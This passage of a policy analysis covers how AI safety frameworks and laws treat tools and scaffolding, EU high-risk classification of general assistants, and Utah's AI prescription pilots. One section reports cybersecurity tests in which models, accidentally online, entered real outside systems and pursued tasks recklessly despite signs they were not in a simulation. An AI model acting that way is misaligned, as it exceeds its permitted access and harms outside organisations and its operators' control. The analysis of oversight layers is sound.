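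Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model could contribute substantially to them. An outcome qualifies only if, among other things, nobody could bring it about with existing resources "without access to general-purpose AI". A catastrophe that specialist tools already made possible would therefore not qualify. Meta covers specialist tools indirectly, because its list of worrying abilities includes operating biological design software.

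Anthropic's policy has the widest scope on paper. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models, whether general-purpose or specialist. The reports also cover models used only internally if their risks from automated research or sabotage by the AI itself significantly exceed those already reported. Whether specialist models are covered is mostly a theoretical question for Anthropic, since its main product, Claude, is a general-purpose model.

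Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a compute threshold like the ones in the laws. Meta considers compute when it picks similar models for comparison, and may publish a new report if an update uses substantially more of it. Companies need a proxy such as compute less than regulators do, because they can test their own models directly. But without a compute threshold, outsiders find it harder to check whether a company has applied its policy correctly, because they need access to the model to judge whether its abilities are "high-impact", whereas anyone can compare a compute figure with 10^26.

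### Testing a model with its tools

The companies refer to capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers might improve the instructions, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further on the task. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments to elicitation in seven companies' policies, including the 2025 versions from all five companies discussed here.

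Without elicitation, a test can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its policy's history that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which a program collects several answers and keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The company judged that it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the models, and began to track such gaps.

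Google DeepMind seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. The tests are meant to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model, so testers have to forecast what customers will build. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the company's framework does not name it in this rule.

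Under Microsoft's framework, deeper assessments can include fine-tuning a model for the ability being tested, arranging several agents to work together, and connecting whichever tools and plug-ins produce the best results. OpenAI aims to test with the best scaffolds available at the time and to adjust its methods to the access outsiders will have. For example, if it plans to release a model's parameters, the tests should include fine-tuning.

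Meta sets out this link between access and testing in most detail. The table shows what its testers add in cybersecurity evaluations.

| Planned use of the model | Additions to the base model |
|---|---|
| Internal use and further development | None specified |
| Meta's own apps, or an API without fine-tuning | Scaffolding and tools |
| Public release of the parameters, or an API with fine-tuning | Scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning |

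This is sensible for outside users, who can add only what their access permits, but less convincing for Meta's own staff, who can connect a model to almost anything. The framework partly makes up for this by allowing a model to reach Meta's highest risk level before release if it could contribute to a catastrophe during further development. Meta gives building scaffolding around the model as an example of such development.

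Under Meta's cybersecurity thresholds, a scaffold could change a model's risk rating. Meta first tests the model on simple security puzzles, giving it ten independent attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta treats the risk as moderate or lower and need not run harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back the release until harder and more realistic tests are complete.

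Suppose that all the puzzles in a category are equally hard and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^10

P is 40% when p is 5% and reaches 75% when p is about 13%. A scaffold that raised the success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 13% would therefore trigger the harder tests, although the model would still fail most attempts.

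Meta promises to test agents with a scaffold designed for the task and enough tokens for the results to stop improving, or as many as the model can process at once. Its staff also read records of the tests to look for failures that would be easy to fix. If an agent fails because it cannot open a file, for example, that is weak evidence of how dangerous it would be in better software.

Anthropic's current policy does not require evaluations to use scaffolding or any particular tools. It does require the company to describe its evaluations and their results in each Risk Report, and the company has promised to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic removed some of its more specific testing requirements in 2024 because it had found that methods can go out of date as research advances. This is a fair reason not to name a particular scaffold, but a weaker reason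 to leave out scaffolding altogether, since Google DeepMind mentions it without specifying any software.

Some thresholds take tools into account even without a rule about testing. One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and some capacity for independent action and deception. The same model could therefore meet this threshold when used in an AI company's research systems but not in a chat window. Anthropic's column heading, "Capability or usage threshold", is accurate because access and reliance depend on how people use a model.

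Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds based on how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's applies, among other cases, if AI progress doubles its usual rate for reasons that probably include automation, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, so a ninefold improvement would become an 81-fold one. A company that measures actual progress includes the effect of every tool and scaffold its researchers use.

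Google DeepMind expects faster research to come from models integrated into workflows rather than from a model alone. A thief who stole only the model's parameters would therefore gain less, and the company gives this as a reason not to recommend its strictest security level for models that merely accelerate research.

### When a company adds tools later

A company may give a model a browser months after testing it thoroughly, so each company's safety policy needs some way to determine whether the earlier results still apply.

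Anthropic's policy accounts for improvements made after training mainly through scheduled Risk Reports, each of which must cover the models in use at the time. An earlier version addressed these improvements more directly by requiring comprehensive tests after they had accumulated for six months, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). The current version also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but an old model with a new tool may not count as one.

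Google DeepMind normally checks for important changes when it finishes a round of further training. If a new version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier safety judgement, the company repeats the full assessment. Its safety framework has no similar trigger for a tool added without further training. The company would depend on having foreseen the tool in its original tests or on noticing a problem through monitoring after release.

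OpenAI's framework covers significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or adding major features. Meta's goes furthest, listing code execution, agent scaffolding, biological analysis tools, automated research and new types of input or output among the changes that can require a new report if they materially increase dangerous abilities. A model with smaller changes inherits the underlying model's risk rating and keeps at least equivalent safeguards.

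Meta's distinction between large and small changes is useful because it avoids a full set of tests for every plug-in. But Meta decides for itself which changes count as large, and ten small additions together could matter more than one large one. Small changes can also add up under the EU's one-third rule when several companies modify a model in turn.

These commitments apply to the companies' own releases. The seller of the contract-review tool can add a browser and an email account without following the model developer's policy, and the developer may not know about the change. The developer can only test in advance with the kinds of tools customers are likely to add. Meta says it tries to account for tools and scaffolding that already exist elsewhere, and may also study combinations with other models.

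### How much difference scaffolding makes

In the Joint Research Centre study, Burden and colleagues cite Davidson and colleagues' *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) on the effects of tools and scaffolding. That paper is a review of earlier research and contains no new experiments. It covers techniques that improve a model after its initial training: tools, better prompts, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and further training on generated data.

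Davidson and colleagues compared the techniques using what they called compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the technique. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than five on the relevant benchmark, and some had more than 20. Fine-tuning a model to use such a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training.

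A gain of this size would matter for the compute thresholds in the laws. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and someone adds a scaffold that gives a fivefold gain. On the tasks where the scaffold helps, and only on those, the system should perform like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. The compute counted under the law would still be 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because scaffolding adds no training compute. The original estimates of the gain, however, come from models that are now several generations old.

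OpenAI's programming experiments from 2025 compared one model, o1-ioi, with and without a scaffold. The scaffold, a hand-built strategy for choosing which programs to submit, raised the model's Codeforces rating by 407 points. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the version with the strategy should score about 91% against the version without it. At the 2024 informatics olympiad, the model scored 37% higher with the strategy than with programs chosen at random.

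This evidence is strong for programming contests, but they suit scaffolding unusually well because software can run thousands of candidate programs and compare their outputs, which isn't a way to check thousands of draft letters. A particular scaffold's advantage may also be short-lived, since o3 later did better without this one. However, a new model can benefit from new scaffolds too.

More assistance does not always improve an AI system's performance. Lee and colleagues, for example, found that extra biological information did not reliably help the agents they tested. A company therefore can't assume that one elaborate setup will show the most a model can do, and may need to try several.

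These experiments measured how well systems did a given kind of task, not how many kinds they could do. Tools such as a browser do more to widen the range of tasks a system can do. Scaffolding can also narrow a product, as in some medical assistants, but the underlying model usually keeps its broader abilities.

A specialist model benefits much less from being connected to new tools. A program that lists legal moves turns Ruoss and colleagues' chess model from a nearly useless player into a very strong one, but the model still only plays chess. Connecting it to a browser would achieve nothing, because it cannot read a page or decide where to click.

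### Should a model's generality include its tools?

Burden and colleagues argue that a regulator should consider the components developers can add to a model when deciding whether it is general-purpose. They base this on the AI Act's definition, which covers both a model's capabilities and whether developers can build it into other systems. If developers are expected to build the model into larger systems, its performance in those systems is evidence of its capabilities.

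They give two practical reasons. The first is that a language model needs an interface to be usable. Without one, it is an "inert matrix", since nobody can give it an instruction. A good interface also lets users correct mistakes over several exchanges, so the model completes tasks it would have failed in a single attempt. The second reason is that tools extend what the model can do. Web search supplies information missing from the training data, and a calculator makes up for weak arithmetic, so the model can solve harder mathematical problems.

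Even the simplest benchmark needs software to present the questions and collect the answers, so every test of a model is a test of a small system that includes this software. A regulator who rules out all other scaffolding is still testing the model with a very basic scaffold.

A general assistant with access to the chess engine Stockfish can play better than any human, but nearly all of that skill comes from Stockfish. Counting it as the model's own ability would mean crediting the model with whatever its tools can do. The model contributes the ability to recognise that a chess engine would help, give it the position and use the answer. A model that can do this with engines, databases and calculators it has never seen before is more general than one that cannot, even if the two score equally well without tools.

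A serious practical objection to including tools is that a model's maker cannot foresee everything other people will connect to it, particularly if anyone can download the parameters. Some of the tools may not exist yet when the company has to decide whether the law applies. A specialist model might suddenly become general-purpose because an unrelated company released a plug-in, and the model's maker would then need documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content.

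Testing every combination of tools is also impractical. With 20 optional tools, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. At one hour per test, running them one after another would take about 120 years, and testing different scaffolds or instructions would add to that.

Burden and colleagues say it could be important for policymakers to establish which components a model has access to during assessment. A regulator could publish a standard set, such as a basic scaffold, a calculator, a code runner and web search, and update it on a fixed date each year. Every company would then face the same conditions, and a new plug-in would not change any model's status between updates. Burden and colleagues do not settle how many components should count. That choice could decide borderline cases, since a calculator alone might raise a model's quantitative reasoning score enough to bring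 its average above the threshold.

A standard set of tools would answer most of the objection, though it would leave out unusual tools. That seems acceptable for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, because few models would change category. A chatbot's model already qualifies without tools, and no tool would make a weather model qualify. Small language models that can follow instructions but know little are the most likely to be affected, since search and a code runner would make up for much of what they lack.

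Considering only a model's official tools is less acceptable for judging danger than for assigning a legal category. A single unusual tool could give an already general model a hazardous ability, and attackers will not restrict themselves to the official set. Safety tests therefore have to follow what people actually do with models, even if the legal category stays fixed. The companies' policies are closer to this approach. Google DeepMind tests for systems that people will probably build, and Meta tests for tools that already exist. Both are more manageable than testing for every possible tool.

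### AI agents under the AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so it divides duties as usual between the model's provider and the company that builds the agent.

Under the Commission's one-third rule, adding tools to a model does not make a company the model's provider, because scaffolding uses no training compute, however much it changes what the system can do. A firm could turn a chatbot's model into an agent able to run a company's computers without becoming the model's provider. Heavy retraining might make a firm the provider even if it improved the model only slightly.

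The EU's code of practice tries to address this through the original provider's safety tests. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and its safety chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, drawn mainly from that chapter, requires state-of-the-art elicitation so that companies do not underestimate a model's capabilities. The code lists scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning among the elicitation methods. Under the code, the tests should match both the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the provider expects others to use it.

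This limits what a provider has to foresee. The provider need not test its model with every plug-in, but it could reasonably be expected to foresee that customers would connect a model sold for office work to email and a calendar.

The EU AI Act still covers two kinds of agent poorly. One uses a general-purpose model that is not advanced enough for the systemic-risk duties. The model's provider must document it, but does not have to test it for dangerous behaviour with tools. The other uses an advanced model with a new kind of tool that the model's provider could not reasonably have expected. In that case the agent's builder knows most about the danger, but may have few duties under the Act unless it sells the agent for a high-risk use.

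The contract-review tool could become an agent of this sort if its seller let it negotiate by email, sign agreements and make payments. It would then be much more powerful than the version that only marked risky clauses, but its stated purpose, helping law firms with contracts, might not change. The law would treat it differently only if one of the new functions matched a listed high-risk use.

### When a bounded test reached real systems

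An AI system can be connected to far more than its assignment requires. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to complete bounded exercises and told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

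Each test system was a specialist by its stated purpose, with one job in one field for a limited time. A list of its intended tools would not have included access to other organisations' computers. Anyone who classified the system from the instructions or the test plan would have missed the connection that made the accident possible.

The network connection alone was not enough to cause the harm, either, because a weather model with the same connection would only have produced forecasts. The harm required both a model that could understand unfamiliar systems and work out what to do in them, and access that its operators did not know it had. This supports testing models with tools, but testers can only assess the connections they know about.

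Anthropic has since resumed cybersecurity testing with outside evaluators and set security requirements for them, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The article recommends several independent layers of protection, including access controls, monitoring and approval steps, so that safety does not depend on the model following its instructions. Blocking a system's network connection limits it more reliably than instructing it to do only one task. Operators can apply these controls to any agent, whatever its legal category.

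## Medical assistants built on general-purpose models

Scaffolding can restrict a general-purpose model as well as extend it. A company can take a model that responds to questions on almost any topic and build software around it that limits it to one job, such as choosing an acne cream. Two pilot programmes in Utah show which parts of a doctor's work the state has accepted as narrow enough for software to do.

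Both programmes belong to Utah's AI Learning Laboratory, which lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend certain state rules for a company. Without such a suspension, a company whose software authorised prescriptions could face action for practising without a licence.

### Renewing prescriptions with Doctronic

The earlier pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, which also runs a free health chatbot. Doctronic reports that its system has handled more than 14 million chats. The state's relief covers only prescription renewals, and Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) expressly excludes the company's other services. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

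To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle. The software reads the drug's name and dose, checks that the label carries the patient's name and searches Surescripts, a prescription data service, for anything more recent. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in their health, and the software compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If everything fits, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

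Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The list excludes controlled substances, but Aaron and Robertson (2026) point out in *The First AI Drug Prescriber* that it includes antidepressants, hormones and anticlotting agents. Although the list is long, each renewal is a limited decision because another clinician has already chosen the drug and dose.

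In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state describes the incidents reported so far as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. That is somewhat reassuring, but the ratings rest on case analyses that Doctronic submitted.

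### Starting acne treatment with Nolla

The pilot with Nolla Health, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI can issue a patient's first prescription. It is open to adults with mild or moderate acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

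ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system offers only treatments applied to the skin. According to Nolla, it can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance.

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Which acne treatment to start, if any |
| Permitted drugs | 191, with no controlled substances | A short list of topical treatments |
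| Doctors approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A regular sample |

Accounts of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews "at least weekly", then monthly reviews of a 10% sample plus every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor. It also reports that two doctors must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

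Nolla can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third cannot begin before 28 December 2026.

The agreement target is a reasonable test. If doctors really agreed with only 90% of the AI's choices, the chance of seeing 95% agreement or better in 100 cases would be about 6%. The safety target is much weaker. If each patient has a probability p of a serious adverse event, the chance of seeing none among n patients is:

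P = (1 − p)^n

If a treatment seriously harms 3% of patients, there is still about a 5% chance of seeing no serious harm in 100 patients. With 500 patients, the rate of harm would have to be about 0.6% to give the same chance. A run of 100 patients without serious harm therefore cannot rule out a rate of one in 40, which would be alarming for an acne cream. The better reason to expect little harm is that doctors have used these treatments for decades.

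### What the state accepted as narrow

Neither company appears to have disclosed which model its product runs on. Doctronic's agreement refers to a "multi-agent AI system". It also requires the company to tell patients they are dealing with generative AI, and the safety plan includes checks for hallucinations (invented statements), so the product very probably contains a language model. In a press release, Nolla Health describes its technology only as "proprietary AI". Nolla may not need a general-purpose model, since a small image classifier and a set of rules could turn a face scan and a questionnaire into a choice from a list.

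Doctronic's agreement sets out the task, the drugs, the steps the software must follow and the amount of human review. It does not require a specialist model or, apparently, any particular model. This is a sensible way to define a narrow product, but if Doctronic replaced the model after its first 250 patients, the doctors' early approvals would be evidence about software that no longer made the decisions. Requiring another period of full review after a change of model would fix this.

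Utah's relief covers one task, whereas a person with a medical licence can treat many conditions. Even so, Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania quoted by Sunil, sees the Doctronic pilot as giving "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts want such systems to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. This is easier when the task is narrow, because an examiner can test the one decision the software will make, and gets harder if the task grows. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that they hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases if renewals proved safe.

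### Five ways to narrow a product

A company can narrow a general-purpose model in at least five ways, and some are much more dependable than others.

| Method | Example | Does it hold whatever the model generates? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt restricts the model to acne | No |
| Refusals | The model declines questions about heart disease | No |
| Fixed list of outputs | Ordinary software rejects any treatment not on the list | Yes, for prescriptions |
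| Restricted tools | The system has no connection for ordering opioids | Yes, for actions that need the missing tool |
| Human review | A doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Mostly, if the doctor checks carefully |

Instructions and refusals work only if the model behaves as intended. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024; journal version in *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025). They instructed two popular language models to stay within the guidelines of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and then asked for help with clinical decisions. In a range of scenarios, the models readily gave the kind of advice the FDA would regulate as the output of a medical device.

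The models in that experiment are more than two years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more often. But a company that relies on instructions alone still has to estimate how often they will fail, and that rate can change with every new model.

Suppose instead that the model has to choose from a fixed list of 12 treatments by returning a code from 1 to 12, which an ordinary program looks up. If the model returns 13, or a paragraph about antibiotics, the program finds no match and sends the case to a doctor. A patient therefore can't get the system to prescribe a treatment that isn't on the list, however cleverly they word the request.

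The list of permitted treatments does not ensure that the model picks the right one. For example, the list might include retinoids, acne drugs that doctors usually avoid prescribing in pregnancy, and a model that overlooked a patient's answer about pregnancy could choose one. An ordinary rule that removes retinoids from the list whenever a patient reports being pregnant would prevent this, provided the patient answered correctly.

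A list of drugs also does not control what a chatbot tells patients. Doctronic's software could refuse a renewal correctly and still give bad advice about stopping the drug. The company plans to have a language model review every conversation. This should catch many errors, but the reviewing model can also make mistakes, perhaps the same ones.

Restricting a system's tools can prevent an action completely, but it can also deprive the system of information, and even a product with a narrow task may need broad information to do it well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic's pilot should require access to patients' existing electronic health records. Without that access, the software depends largely on what patients remember and choose to report. The records might allow it to detect a worrying blood test result, but it would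 also hold far more private data.

A doctor who approves each prescription can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, while later review can only limit the damage. If reviewers check a 10% sample afterwards, they have a 90% chance of missing a given wrong prescription. Sampling is better at finding repeated errors. If the same error affected 20 patients in a month, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

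These differences could also determine whether the European Commission counts a product as a general-purpose system. An assistant that can only return a code from 1 to 12 cannot serve multiple purposes, even if the model it is built on could.

### Intended use in US device law

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whether it contains a small image classifier or the most advanced language model. The maker's claims are therefore important evidence of that intent.

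Some software that advises health professionals is exempt. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* summarises the conditions as they stood in 2024. The advice had to be non-urgent, and the software had to:

- offer alternatives;
- explain the basis for its advice and supply evidence;
- avoid processing images or signals, such as scans or heart traces; and
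- include ways to keep professionals from trusting it too readily.

The FDA can revise its guidance without new legislation, so the details may have changed. The conditions are meant to leave the final decision to a professional who has time and can see the reasoning.

A language model can easily fail to meet these conditions. For example, if a doctor describes a patient with sudden chest pain, the model might name one diagnosis and one drug to give immediately. This fails the conditions because the advice is urgent and offers no alternatives. Weissman and colleagues point out that chatbots are hard to keep within the exemption because they respond in free text, which is also why they are useful.

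Nolla's app would have had difficulty meeting the 2024 conditions because it analyses pictures of faces and gives its decision to patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) is not an endorsement and leaves Nolla subject to all federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the system is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe. A product can therefore be narrow enough for a state's pilot and still need federal permission.

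General chatbots usually fall outside medical device rules. According to *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of research on health chatbots, these rules may not cover a language model if its maker did not design it for medical purposes or intend it to replace clinical judgement. The review describes this as a gap that has let language models into medical use.

### Two products on one model

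Suppose two companies build products on the same language model. One sells a general chatbot with a notice that it does not give medical advice. The other sells a diagnostic assistant, advertised to patients as a way to find out what is causing their symptoms. A woman tells each product that her chest hurts when she climbs stairs. Both reply, in the same words, that she may have angina and should see a doctor soon.

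The table shows the main US duties, assuming that the FDA treats the assistant as a device and the chatbot as a general product.

| Duty | General chatbot | Diagnostic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Get FDA permission before sale | No | Depends on the risk |
| Keep quality controls and report serious injuries | Not under device law | Generally yes |
| Get changes to the software reviewed | No | Sometimes, unless the FDA has agreed to them in advance |
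| Get state permission to issue prescriptions | Yes, if it issues any | Yes, if it issues any |
| Meet state rules for frontier models | The model's developer, if the model qualifies | The same |

There are practical reasons to regulate a medical assistant differently from a general chatbot. The assistant's maker has chosen a use, so a regulator can check how often its diagnoses are right. Nobody can test a general chatbot on every illness, every way of describing it and every other subject that people might raise. If the ability to discuss symptoms were enough to make a product a medical device, the FDA might have to review every chatbot and perhaps every search engine. Advertising also changes how people behave, because a patient who has paid for a diagnosis is more likely to act on it than someone who asked a chatbot out of curiosity.

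But the woman with chest pain faces the same danger if either answer is wrong. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* finds that people increasingly use general-purpose language models for health decisions, although providers state that the models are not for clinical decision-making. Once a provider knows that many of its customers ignore this statement, it becomes a poor description of what the product is for.

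The rule can also reward the wrong choices. A company may need FDA permission if it picks one medical task, tests its product and advertises the result, but may not if it leaves the product open to every question. Utah's agreement with Nolla, which covers a few skin creams, adds to the contrast by barring the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

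Even the specialist product can be hard to assess if it answers in free text, because testers cannot list everything it might write. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general abilities of an adapted language model conflict with the approach of EU device law, which also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. The manufacturer has to identify, estimate and reduce its device's risks. This is manageable if the product chooses its answers from a fixed list. With 12 treatments and four levels of severity, there are 48 combinations, and testers can check each one for patients with particular allergies or other conditions.

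The case for treating the two products differently is strongest for review before sale, because reviewers need a defined use to test, and much weaker for duties that begin after release. The maker of a widely used chatbot could track serious health incidents and report them to the FDA without first proving that the chatbot can diagnose angina. Regulators would then learn how often general chatbots harm people who use them as doctors, which they can't learn from a disclaimer or a narrow pilot.

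## General assistants sold for any use

The seller of a general assistant, unlike the maker of a diagnostic one, may advertise it for any task and let customers choose how to use it. This causes a problem for the EU's high-risk rules, which depend on a product's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of an assistant's purpose if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule those uses out. Software companies object that this would make nearly every general assistant high-risk.

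### How the draft determines a product's purpose

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. A system is also high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruiters as an example. General assistants are more likely to become high-risk through Annex III, because they can do many of the tasks it lists.

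Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. A use outside that purpose may still be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines separately.

Paragraph 12 of the draft applies this definition to general-purpose systems and others with several purposes. An authority would also look at the provider's contracts, terms of service and usage policy. If the provider presents the system as broadly useful in these materials and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the system is high-risk, even if most customers only use it to write emails. A ban in the terms of service does not change this classification if the provider's examples or advertising promote the banned use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

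The contract-review tool would normally stay outside the high-risk class under this rule, because its seller offers it only for contracts. US device law usually doesn't regulate a general chatbot, because its maker makes no medical claims. Under paragraph 12, however, the maker would have to actively exclude high-risk uses to keep it outside the high-risk class.

According to the European Commission, the rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) treats this as a second condition, so a system is high-risk only if its provider has not excluded high-risk uses and those uses are also foreseeable. But "in particular" suggests a typical case rather than a separate condition. The choice of reading doesn't affect the leading assistants, which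 can clearly do high-risk tasks such as ranking CVs. It could matter for a weak, carelessly advertised assistant, which would not be high-risk on Jones Day's reading if it could not do any of the listed tasks.

### One assistant sold in three ways

Suppose a company sells an assistant built on a language model it developed, and an employer asks the assistant to rank 200 applicants for a warehouse job. The table shows how the seller's materials would affect the result under the draft, once the high-risk rules apply. The software is the same in all three versions.

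| Version | Marketing | Terms of service | High-risk when sold? | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | "One assistant for all your work" | No mention of high-risk uses | Yes | The seller |
| Contradictory | The same slogan, plus a customer's story about shortlisting applicants | Ban on use in hiring | Yes | The seller |
| Consistent | An assistant for drafting and research, with a clear warning against listed high-risk uses | Ban on the same uses, repeated in the instructions and technical documents | No | Probably the employer |

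In the silent version, hiring is part of "all your work", and nothing in the seller's materials excludes it. The seller is therefore the provider of a high-risk system before the employer uploads any applications. The employer is a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, and has separate duties. For example, Uuk reports that from 2 December 2027 certain deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system.

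In the contradictory version, the terms forbid the use, but the customer's story shows buyers how to do it. The employer may have broken its contract, but the assistant is still high-risk and the seller is still its provider.

The case is harder if the seller keeps the broad slogan and the ban but removes the story about hiring. One could argue that "all your work" still promotes use in hiring, or that a clear ban limits the general claim. Many real products are probably like this, and paragraph 12 gives no example that settles the question.

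According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), tools that score, filter or rank candidates will typically be high-risk. Tools that only organise the data in CVs, find duplicate applications or schedule interviews may be exempt under Article 6(3), provided they do not affect the substance of a decision. A system for a listed use is never exempt if it profiles people. If the employer had asked the assistant only to schedule interviews, that use would probably not be high-risk. But this would not help the seller of the silent version, whose duties depend on what the assistant is for, not on what one customer did with it.

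### When the customer becomes the provider

Article 25(1) lists three ways in which another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the result is still high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

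Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose, could apply to the employer in the consistent version, because the seller offered an assistant for drafting and research and the employer turned it into a recruitment tool. If the rule applies, the employer would have to manage the tool's risks, arrange human oversight, test the tool and show that it conforms to the Act, even though the employer did not build the software.

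Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of a specific system once a new provider takes over. But it must still give the new provider technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing. Authorities can fine companies that break this duty.

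The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The seller in the consistent version could easily say this in the same documents as its ban on use in hiring. The employer would then have a provider's duties without the help it needs to meet them, and it would be sensible to stop or buy a proper recruitment tool. The employer might instead cite Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components and has no such exception. But a seller that had banned the use could fairly object to supporting it.

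It is also uncertain whether using a product differently is enough to change its intended purpose. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, thinks it is. Its July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), argues that any high-risk use of a general-purpose system by a customer falls under Article 25(1)(c). On that view, a manager who pasted three CVs into a chatbot could make the whole company a provider. If use alone is not enough, the consistent version might have no high-risk provider, even though the assistant would rank the applicants in the same way.

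One possible dividing line is whether the customer has set up a repeatable process, such as by giving its recruiters fixed instructions for ranking applicants. The European Commission has not yet chosen a dividing line and is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small developers, asks for examples and for confirmation that ordinary configuration and fine-tuning would not unexpectedly make a company a provider, with the duties that follow.

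### Would nearly every assistant be high-risk?

In its July response, BSA claims that paragraph 12 and two related paragraphs would "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. It points out that providers often cannot see or control what their customers do, and that they usually set limits through contracts and product documents. It wants a system to stay outside the high-risk class if the provider presents it as general-purpose and not specifically designed for a high-risk use.

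This condition would be much weaker than the one in the draft. A seller can state that an assistant was not specifically designed for hiring without telling employers to avoid using it for hiring. The seller of the silent version could add that statement, change nothing else and leave the employer responsible.

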